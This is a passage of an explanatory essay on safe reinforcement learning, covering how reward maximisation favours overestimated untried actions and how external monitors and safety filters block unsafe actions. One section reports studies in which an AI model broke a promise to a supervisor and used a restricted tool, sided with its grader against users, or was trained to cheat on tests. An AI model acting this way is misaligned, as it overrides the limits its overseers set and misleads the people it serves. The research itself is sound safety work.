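# Why reward-maximising agents take unsafe actions, and what external safety layers can guarantee

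## Reward, experience and the idea of an external check

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots, driving, trading and healthcare. It does not guarantee that any single action will be safe. The agent favours the action it estimates will earn the most reward, and that estimate may be wrong. Even when the estimate is right, the action may carry a small chance of disaster.

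One response is to leave the agent unchanged and add a safety layer, a second component that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks, replaces or alters the unacceptable ones. Most of the theory of safety layers comes from robotics and vehicle control, where designers can use the laws of motion to predict fairly well what an action will do. Software agents built on language models act in settings that have no such laws, so much of the theory does not apply to them.

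### A drone with a package

Suppose a drone has to carry a package across a town without hitting a building. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in the *Communications of the ACM*, draws the town as a grid of cells. From each cell the drone can fly north, east, south or west, and wind sometimes pushes it off course. In one cell beside a building, the action "north" takes the drone one cell north with probability $p$ and into the building with probability $1-p$.

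The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states $S$, where a state holds everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next (here the drone's cell, and in a richer model its speed, its battery charge and the positions of other aircraft);
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
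- a reward function $r(s,a)$, which in the drone's case might pay a large sum for reaching the customer, charge a little for every step and charge more for a crash;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A model that left out the drone's speed would violate this assumption, because where the drone goes next from a given cell also depends on its speed.

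A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery worth 100 that comes twenty steps from now adds about 82 to it. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Training looks for the policy that solves

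$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything random: the starting point, the wind, and the policy's own choices if they are random. The agent isn't given the true values, so it estimates them from experience, usually with a neural network. Training produces a rule called the learned policy, which proposes an action in every situation, including those for which training provided little information.

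### Three occasions for harm

An agent that always took the action it currently rated best would never find out whether another was better. So during training it also explores, often by picking a random action some fixed share of the time. If a drone does this on one step in ten and chooses evenly among four directions, exploration will send it towards the wall on an average of one in forty visits to a cell beside one. A crash in a simulator is harmless, but on a real street it could destroy the drone or do worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) calls the study of how agents can meet safety requirements during this phase safe exploration. In a demonstration in the overview article, a second drone actively tries to ram the learner. An agent without any safety layer eventually learned to dodge, but it had collisions while learning.

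Once a policy is deployed after training, it no longer tries random actions, but it can still act unsafely. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) trained a simulated racing car on five tracks with only left-hand corners, none sharper than 85 degrees. They then ran it on three tracks with right turns and corners of up to 135 degrees, and it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. They point out that the policy issues its action in an unfamiliar corner exactly as it does in a familiar one, so nothing in its output shows that conditions differ from those in training. With a safety layer around the same policy, the car did not crash in any of the 60 laps, provided the tyres had the grip that the layer's model assumed. These are preliminary simulations of one small car, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

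An agent can also learn from a fixed dataset, such as the logs of human pilots, without acting until training is finished. Nothing can crash during such training, but the agent also cannot test a mistaken estimate. If the logs contain no case of a drone flying under a particular bridge, then flying under it is an unsupported action, one that the training data contains rarely or never in that situation, and its estimated value is a guess. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) notes that even after its method has made the agent cautious about costs, some highly rewarded actions may still be unsafe, and the estimates for actions outside the data may still be poor. Maximisation makes this problem worse because it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

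### Failure states and averages

A designer will accept a few bad outcomes of some kinds, such as late deliveries, in exchange for speed, but other outcomes must never happen. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example that drones should never fall out of the sky. It collects such outcomes into a set $\mathcal{F}$ of failure states, which the designer has declared must never be reached. A designer can define this set with a margin function $g$ that is negative on the failure states and nowhere else. For the drone, $g(s)$ could be the distance from its hull to the nearest wall, minus the smallest gap the designer will tolerate.

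Safety in this strict sense is a condition on every step of every flight. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put it next to the objective as

$$\Pr\left[\, s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \ \text{for all } t \,\right] = 1.$$

An agent can be unsafe even if it has avoided failure so far. A drone that has not hit anything yet will still crash if it is flying towards a wall too fast to stop. The theory therefore uses a safe set, which is a set of states from which the drone can avoid failure indefinitely.

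The objective $J$ contains no such condition. It is an average, and an average lets gains pay for losses. Say that a narrow alley saves the drone time worth 10 units of reward compared with the wide avenue, and that gusts in the alley cause a crash on 1% of flights. The designer, wanting safety, sets a penalty of 500 for a crash. The alley is then worth

$$10 - 0.01 \times 500 = 5$$

more than the avenue. The best policy flies through the alley every time. It has made no error, and it has weighed the penalty exactly as the formula demands. Over a hundred deliveries, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%.

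Something similar happened in the overview article's other demonstration, where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell and the reward function penalised crashes. The agent without a safety layer still learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings.

An obvious reply is that the penalty of 500 was too small. A reward-maximising agent would avoid the alley if the penalty exceeded the gain divided by the probability of a crash, which is 1,000 here. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) supports this reply. It proves that in a system without randomness, where failure follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe when it starts in any state where safety is still possible. Any larger penalty also works, without reducing performance on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning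 by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large a penalty must be for safe actions to have higher values than unsafe ones.

A suitable penalty is hard to choose and hard to learn from. The designer needs to know the crash rate to set the threshold, which is 10,000 at one crash in a thousand. The agent has to estimate the rate as well. With a penalty of 1,500 and a true rate of 1%, the avenue is the better choice, but an agent that has seen few crashes and estimates the rate at 0.5% will calculate an expected loss of only 7.5 and take the alley. Delay reduces the penalty's effect further. If the crash comes twenty steps after the turn into the alley and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a penalty of 1,500 is discounted to about 182 when the agent chooses its route. Massiani and colleagues found the same effect in general form. Their threshold grows exponentially with the time between losing control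 and failing, so a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large penalty.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) compares penalties for falling into a pool of lava in a small grid where a quarter of the agent's moves went astray. With small penalties the agent kept falling in, and with large ones it learned slowly. The paper also gives a toy case in which each step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away and ends the episode. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, failing at once gives a total penalty of 1 and reaching the goal gives 2, so the optimal policy heads straight for the unsafe state. The penalty for entering it has to exceed 2 before this changes. In general, the penalty size derived in the paper grows when episodes can last longer and when the agent's actions have less influence on the outcome. Even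 with a penalty of that size, the policy only makes failure as unlikely as the environment allows.

Penalties have two more limitations. Many training methods reward a policy for keeping its choices somewhat random, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough penalty makes such policies safe to within any tolerance the designer picks, but they still don't meet the strict condition. Penalties also work poorly when the designer is willing to permit a little risk. Massiani and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action and a risky one in which the best policy within the permitted risk takes the risky action 10% of the time. The optimal policy under a penalty always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the agent might settle on any of them.

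All of these theorems, moreover, describe the optimal policy. Training produces an approximation to it, and Massiani and colleagues leave approximation errors aside.

### Reward, constraint or block

The overview article sorts safe reinforcement learning methods into three kinds. A designer can change the reward, as in the alley; add a second signal, a cost, and tell the agent to maximise reward while keeping the cost within a limit; or block unsafe actions at run time. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) reports an older scheme, from a 2015 survey by García and Fernández, with two branches: methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Run-time blocking fits that scheme awkwardly because it continues after exploration ends.

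A cost limit means the designer doesn't have to find the right penalty, but it usually limits only the average cost. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the best policy under the limit takes the action that incurs the cost half of the time, to show that a hard block would lose reward by forbidding that action. This seems a fair objection to a hard block if the cost represents spilled coffee, but the same example supports the block if the cost represents a mid-air collision. Oh and colleagues object to average limits for this reason, since such limits can permit rare catastrophes on individual runs. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, also note that policies trained under these soft constraints may do well in tests but have no formal guarantee of respecting the constraint.

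Some requirements must hold at every moment, not just on average. A drone, for example, may have to stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, $z_{\min} \le z_t \le z_{\max}$, throughout its flight. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that learning handles such hard limits poorly, and that designers often enforce them from outside.

### Policy, monitor and fallback controller

External safety layers have several names. A shield, in the narrower sense, is a safety layer computed from a finite model of the environment and a formal safety rule. A safety filter usually handles continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. Hsu and colleagues argue that safety filters share one structure despite their different mathematics, and this structure also describes shields well enough.

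In the drone it works like this. Many times a second, the sensors report the state $s$. The learned policy proposes an action $a$, perhaps "north, at full speed". The proposal goes first to the monitor, which holds the specification (the formal statement of what must not happen) and some means of predicting what the action will lead to. The monitor returns a number $\Delta(s,a)$, positive or zero if the action is acceptable and negative if it isn't. An acceptable action goes through to the motors untouched. Otherwise a fallback controller takes over, a simple and trusted routine such as braking or landing. Writing $\pi_{\text{fb}}$ for that routine, the action that the motors receive is

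$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(s,a) \ge 0,\\ \pi_{\text{fb}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters either accept the agent's action or replace it, though some use the nearest acceptable action as the replacement instead of the fallback's choice.

Before allowing an action, the monitor should check that the fallback controller could still keep the drone out of every failure state afterwards. Checking only that the drone will not hit a wall in the next step is too weak, because the drone may already be going too fast to stop. If every action passes the stronger check, the fallback controller can still keep the drone safe at each following step, so the drone can fly indefinitely without the monitor having to check its entire future flight.

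This test does not refer to packages or delivery times, so the same monitor can also guard a policy that photographs roofs. It can guard a badly trained policy as well as a good one, because it does not rely on the policy choosing safe actions. Hsu and colleagues treat this separation of safety from performance as the main attraction of the design. The monitor still has to allow as many actions as it safely can. Rejecting every action would be perfectly safe, but the robot would never move, and they note that customers may return such a robot.

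An external safety filter also has to run on real hardware. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs beyond correct mathematics: recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback if the computation fails. If a drone is flying towards a wall at ten metres a second and its monitor uses a position that is a fifth of a second old, the drone is two metres closer to the wall than the monitor calculates.

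## Why maximising reward favours actions the agent has never tried

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to take actions whose values it has overestimated. The largest overestimates are usually among the unsupported actions, because the agent has the least evidence about them. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent's value estimates for unsupported actions contain large errors.
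2. Taking the highest estimate selects errors that make an action look better than it is.
3. Common training methods calculate the value of one state from the highest estimate in the next, which spreads an overestimate to earlier states.
4. Without feedback from the environment, nothing corrects the overestimate.

The argument does not need a flawed reward. It would apply to a drone whose designer had priced delays and crashes perfectly.

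### Errors in the estimates

If a drone has flown down an avenue a hundred times, its estimate of the avenue's value rests on a hundred outcomes. Its estimate for an alley it has never entered comes from a neural network fitted to other actions in other places. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call mistakes in such estimates extrapolation error and trace them to three causes. The dataset may contain nothing similar to the action. It may contain too few examples to show how often chance events such as gusts occur. Even with enough examples, training fits the network most closely to the actions that are common in the dataset, which may not be the ones the new policy takes.

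For problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, they define the error exactly. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the true value of an action under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)$ the value that someone would calculate by treating the dataset $\mathcal{B}$ as a complete description of the world. The extrapolation error is

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s,a),$$

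so an overestimate gives a negative number. Writing $P_{\mathcal{B}}$ for the transition probabilities in the dataset, and $V_{\mathcal{B}}(s')$ and $\varepsilon(s')$ for the averages of $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ and $\varepsilon$ over the actions that the policy takes in $s'$, the error satisfies

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(P(s'|s,a) - P_{\mathcal{B}}(s'|s,a)\big)\big(r + \gamma V_{\mathcal{B}}(s')\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\varepsilon(s').$$

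The first sum is the agent's error about what this action leads to, weighted by how much those outcomes matter. The second is the discounted error from the states that follow. An agent can therefore misjudge an action it knows well if that action leads to states it doesn't know.

### What taking the maximum does to an error

Errors alone would not favour untried actions. If they were too low as often as too high, they would cancel out across all actions, but not for the action the agent picks.

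Write $\hat{Q}(a)$ for the estimated value of action $a$ in some state. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action:

$$\max_b \hat{Q}(b) \ge \hat{Q}(a) \quad \text{for every } a.$$

Averaging both sides over the possible errors gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_b \hat{Q}(b)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(a)]$. This holds for every action, including the one with the largest average, so

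$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(a)\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(a)\right].$$

When the errors average zero, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action. The average of the highest estimate is therefore at least that value, and equals it only if the same best action has the highest estimate every time. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

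A worked case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the drone has one familiar route, whose value it knows to be 1, and ten routes it has never flown, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates for the ten contain independent errors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single untried route looks better than the familiar one if its error exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

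$$1 - \Phi(1)^{10} \approx 1 - 0.841^{10} \approx 0.82,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. So the drone leaves the good route for a worthless one about 82% of the time. The highest of its eleven estimates averages about 1.59, and the true value of the route it chooses averages 0.18. A drone that ignored its estimates and flew the familiar route would get 1 every time.

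The figure drops to 21% if the errors are half as large, and rises to nearly 100% with a hundred untried routes. It also depends on the errors being independent. A neural network's errors for similar actions tend to resemble each other, and if all ten routes shared a single error, the chance would be 16% again. For a real network, the chance should be somewhere in between. But a vehicle that can set its steering and throttle to any value within a range has far more than ten actions to misjudge. Training a policy against a monitor can select for the monitor's errors in the same way.

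### How one bad guess reaches other states

Q-learning, one of the standard training methods, makes things worse by using the maximum during training as well as at the moment of choice. Each time the data show an action $a$ in state $s$ that earned reward $r$ and led to $s'$, the method moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including actions never taken there in the data. If this maximum is too high by $\delta$, the target is too high by $\gamma\delta$, and the error $k$ steps earlier is $\gamma^k\delta$. In the eleven-route example, the highest estimate exceeds the true best value by an average of 0.59. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 0.48 of that would remain twenty steps before the junction. A drone could fly a long way towards that junction because its estimate for an action there is too high.

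Each state on the way may also have untried actions of its own. If every state adds an overestimate of $b$, the total approaches

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma},$$

or a hundred times $b$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem specific to neural networks, which give similar values to similar inputs. When an overestimated action in $s'$ raises the estimate for a tried action in $s$, the network may also raise its estimates for neighbouring untried actions, including the overestimated one. The paper proves that ordinary training can drive the estimates towards infinity in such a loop.

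A simplified calculation shows how overestimates can grow without limit. Suppose the network always rates some untried action at $c$ times the value of a tried one, and the tried action leads to a similar state where that untried action is available. Each round of training then replaces the tried action's estimated value $Q$ with $r + \gamma c\,Q$. If $\gamma c$ is below 1, the estimate settles at $r/(1-\gamma c)$, which is finite but may be far too high. If $c$ is 1.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then $\gamma c$ is about 1.04, and a hundred rounds multiply the starting value by about 48, before counting new rewards.

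A table of values, with a separate entry for each action, has no such loop, but it has a different defect. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for a substitute world, in which every untried action ends the episode at once and gives a reward equal to the initial value the programmer set for it. That value never changes, because the data contains no examples of the action. Programmers often start every entry at zero. If a drone receives a reward of -1 for each step of its flight and never receives a positive reward, every action in the data has a negative value, so the untried actions, still at zero, have the highest values in the table. Conservative learning methods lower the values of untried actions or keep the policy close to the data.

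### Agents trained on data they did not collect

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether these errors matter in practice, using a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Their learner used an algorithm called Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, or DDPG, which trains two networks. One estimates the value of actions, and the other learns to propose the action that the first rates highest. They trained it on three datasets without letting it act:

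- everything that another DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps of training, with heavy random noise in its actions so that it would try many things;
- the growing record of a second agent that was learning at the same time, so that both agents trained on identical data;
- a million steps from an expert, an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three cases, the learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. This happened even with the first dataset, which contained a wide variety of actions. With the expert's data, which contained almost only good actions, the learner soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value, and it failed to learn the task.

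The second dataset gives the clearest evidence. Both agents used the same algorithm on the same examples, but only one had chosen the actions in those examples. That agent's estimates were stable as it learned, while the other agent did much worse in every trial. A weak algorithm or poor data could not explain the difference, because the agents shared both.

These experiments combine all four premises, so they cannot show how much harm a single final maximisation does. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It trained value estimates using only the actions in the data, with no maximum in the training target. It then found the action with the highest estimate in each state and compared its size with that of the actions in the data. In the table, 1 means that every component of the action is at its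 limit, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Task | Actions in the data | Actions with the highest estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Robotic hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

A figure of 0.99 means that nearly every motor command is at or close to full strength. Layer normalisation, a common technique for stabilising networks, barely helped. It lowered the hopping robot's figure to 0.94 and did not change the other three.

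The paper attributes the pattern to how common neural networks behave outside their training data. The output of a network built from rectified linear units soon follows a straight line as its input moves away from the training examples. If the estimated value is still rising with motor force at the edge of the data, it keeps rising beyond that edge, so the highest estimate is at the robot's physical limit. The effect should be worse for machines with many joints, because a rising estimate along any one of them is enough to move the chosen action outside the data.

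In all four tasks in the table, maximisation moved the choice away from the evidence and towards larger actions. Those actions aren't necessarily bad, since full force may sometimes be right and the table gives no rewards. But the shift is worrying for a physical machine. Maximisation would set a drone to full throttle even if its pilots had always flown at moderate speed.

### Correction by trying the action

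All of this evidence concerns agents that could not act while they learned. If an agent that learns by acting overestimates an untried action, it will take that action, see the result and lower the estimate. Gulcehre and colleagues regard this chance to correct errors as the main difference between the two settings. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful to an agent that can act, because they lead it to explore what it knows least about. Some learning methods are designed to use this effect, a strategy researchers call optimism in the face of uncertainty.

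The trouble is that the agent corrects the estimate by taking the action. In the example of the eleven routes, suppose one flight is enough to reveal a route's true value. The drone will try every route whose estimate exceeds 1, starting with the highest, and then return to the familiar one for good. On average that takes

$$10 \times 0.159 \approx 1.6$$

bad flights. If a bad flight is a late parcel, 1.6 of them is a small price for certainty about the best route. If it is a collision, the drone has already done what it was supposed to avoid, and it may not be in a condition to try the remaining routes. A thousand junctions of this kind would cost about 1,600 bad flights, unless the drone could apply what it learned at one junction to the others.

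One trial is often not enough to reveal a danger. An alley where 1% of flights crash could easily see no crashes in a hundred flights. Feedback therefore corrects large, frequent errors quickly but is slow to correct for rare disasters, which matter more for safety.

An agent also tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates, because it keeps gathering evidence about actions it overestimates and stops trying those it underestimates. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the "hot stove effect", the tendency to neglect an option after an initial bad outcome. Usually this only reduces the agent's reward. It becomes a safety problem if the neglected option is the safe one, as when a drone meets a freak gust on its first flight down the wide avenue and uses the alley from then on.

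Correction stops once a developer has fixed a policy's parameters and deployed it. In an unfamiliar situation, the policy is then in the same position as an agent trained on logs, however much it explored earlier. Learning by acting therefore answers the fourth premise only during training, and only where the mistakes are acceptable.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

A different objection concerns the word "maximise". Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential 2022 essay, argues that deep reinforcement learning does not produce agents that primarily value reward for its own sake. On this view, reward is a mechanism that changes the network. When a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the routines that led to it, such as those for recognising, seeking and putting away rubbish. The robot may end up with a strong tendency to pick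 up rubbish and no concept of reward.

How much Turner's point weakens the argument depends on the training method. In Q-learning, the program takes the action with the highest estimated value, and in DDPG, one network learns to propose actions that a second network rates highly. Both methods work this way whether or not anything in the network amounts to wanting reward, so Turner's point does not weaken the case against them.

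Policy-gradient training does not use such a maximum. It makes an action more probable when it turned out well and less probable when it turned out badly, so it directly strengthens only actions the agent took. Developers of language models mostly use methods of this kind. Turner's account fits these models better, because what such a model does in a new situation depends on which of its learned habits carry over. It would favour untried actions for the reason given above only if it had learned to choose by predicting what will earn reward. The model's own reasoning would then include the maximum, because it would compare possible actions by predicted approval and take the one it rated highest, even if that rating was wrong.

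Researchers have begun to test whether models do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Observing good behaviour isn't enough to measure reward-seeking, because a model that aims to help its users and one that aims to score well act alike as long as the grader rewards helping users. Telling the model what the grader rewards doesn't work either, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested.

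The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks which implied that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured how much more often each style appeared when the grader preferred it than when users did. The documents gave users an opposing preference because, in early trials with only one party's preference in the documents, models tended to infer that everybody else shared it.

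The team applied the method to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and was then given a task it could finish only with that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

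The method passed two checks. In the first, the team trained models to please one known party, and the method correctly identified that party on a set of short coding tasks. The second used a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding style, this model showed a gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model with similar training, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned the cheating less fully.

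These results come from coding and honesty tests on unfinished versions of one company's model, and they may not hold elsewhere. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may never have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs firmly enough to reveal it. This was a course project, much smaller than the original study, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

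*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, offers a possible theoretical explanation for such differences. It models training as a competition between reasoning about reward and separate skills for each task. Reasoning about reward wins if it starts out more effective or improves faster. Variety in training also favours it, because it is useful in many environments at once, and in the model enough variety can make up for a very low starting frequency. The post warns against taking the details seriously. Among other simplifications, the model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds and assumes that practice at the ordinary skill never helps the reward-seeking one.

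Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures making a trait more or less common. The team checked the framework against actual training runs. For a fixed amount of computing, it predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

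Højmark and colleagues' results do not refute the narrow form of Turner's claim. They do not distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that wants approval as a means to something else, so they cannot show that any model values reward intrinsically. They do count against the stronger claim, which some readers have taken from Turner's essay, that trained models never choose actions by thinking about reward. This is enough for the argument about untried actions, because a model that seeks approval as a means will compare actions by predicted approval and make the same errors as one that seeks it for its own sake.

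### Three failures that look alike

Extrapolation error is one possible explanation when an agent does something harmful and unexpected. Asking whether more data on the chosen action would have prevented the choice helps to identify it.

The drone with eleven routes would have kept to the familiar one if it had first flown the worthless route twenty times in a simulator, because those flights would have brought its estimate of that route's reward close to 0. The reward function was correct, but the drone overestimated how much reward the route would earn.

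When the reward is wrongly specified, more data makes no difference or makes things worse. In a well-known example, a simulated racing boat learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses this example to distinguish reward-hacking (earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend) from reward-seeking, since the boat reward-hacked without any concept of reward. The boat's value estimates were accurate, and every further lap would have confirmed that circling earned high reward. Similarly, when the penalty for a crash is too small, more flights through the alley would confirm that it earns more reward than the avenue.

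The third possibility is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently in a new situation but towards the wrong end. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere might have helped, but a million more runs through the original levels would not have, because running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward there.

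This last case resembles extrapolation error, because running right is an unsupported action in a level where the coin has moved, and an agent with value estimates would overrate it. The difference is that the drone had no experience of the route it chose, whereas the coin-seeking agent had a great deal of experience with running right, all of it consistent with two different goals. Reward-seeking is even harder to remove by adding data. Højmark and colleagues observe that a model that correctly predicts its grader earns high reward in every new situation the grader scores, so adding situations gives training nothing to penalise.

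If the agent has value estimates, a developer can also compare them with the reward the policy actually receives, as Fujimoto and colleagues did with their hopping robot. The gap would be small for the circling boat, which received about as much reward as it had estimated, and large for the drone on its worthless route. But measuring the gap requires running the policy, and outside a simulator that means letting it take the action in question.

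## Keeping the learner close to familiar behaviour

If an agent goes wrong mainly on unsupported actions, training it to avoid them might make a safety layer unnecessary. Researchers have tried lowering the estimated values of such actions, capping average costs, limiting how strongly the agent favours high-scoring actions, and penalising departures from a trusted person's behaviour. These restrictions reduce the risk, but the ones that run on real systems do not guarantee that the agent avoids the failure states. The designs with the strongest guarantees require too much computation for realistic problems and rely on a mentor who can take over.

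### Pessimistic value estimates

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the way training fits value estimates to a fixed dataset. Ordinary training moves each estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards its target $y$. Conservative Q-learning also lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. In a single state, it solves

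$$\min_Q \; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathcal{B}}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathcal{B}}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the actions to push down, $\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ gives each action's share of the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With a table of values, the solution is

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

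If the policy always takes an action that human pilots took half the time, the method deducts $\alpha$ from its value. If the pilots took it 1% of the time, the deduction is $99\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's average estimated value is very likely to be no higher than its true value in the states that the data cover, though estimates for individual actions can still be too high. In their experiments, the method often earned two to five times the return of earlier ones.

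The penalty depends on how far the policy departs from the data, whether or not the departure is dangerous. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the method did worse on two simulated running tasks as the share of random actions in the data rose. One would expect this from a penalty that keeps the policy close to whatever the data contain.

Other methods restrict the policy directly to actions that resemble the data. Both approaches leave two gaps. The first is that a familiar action can still be unsafe. If the pilots often flew through an alley where 1% of flights crash, the alley is well supported by the data, and an agent with accurate estimates may still prefer it. The second, which Kumar and colleagues point out, is that the deployed policy may encounter states outside the data, which training never evaluates. If a gust blows the drone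 into a courtyard that no pilot ever entered, the data support none of the actions it could take there.

### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to the usual model and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le C_{\max}.$$

A common way to limit the average cost is to subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. *IR$^3$* (2026) does this for language models, where the cost is an estimate of how much of a response's score comes from reward hacking. It calls the limit a hard constraint, although the limit applies only to an average.

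Suppose the drone's designer gives each crash a cost of 1 and limits the expected cost to 0.002 per flight, ignoring discounting. The alley is faster, but 1% of flights through it crash. The best policy within the limit takes the alley on 20% of trips, which gives exactly the permitted crash rate. This policy meets the constraint, but over 1,000 flights it has about an 86% chance of at least one crash.

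A limit of zero would rule out the alley only if the agent knew that the alley causes crashes, and its cost estimates for untried routes are no more reliable than its reward estimates.

### Sampling from the best fraction

A designer can also make the agent rely less on the estimates instead of correcting them. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, a response to agents that pursue an incomplete goal too hard. For example, such an agent might make money on the stock market even if this causes a crash.

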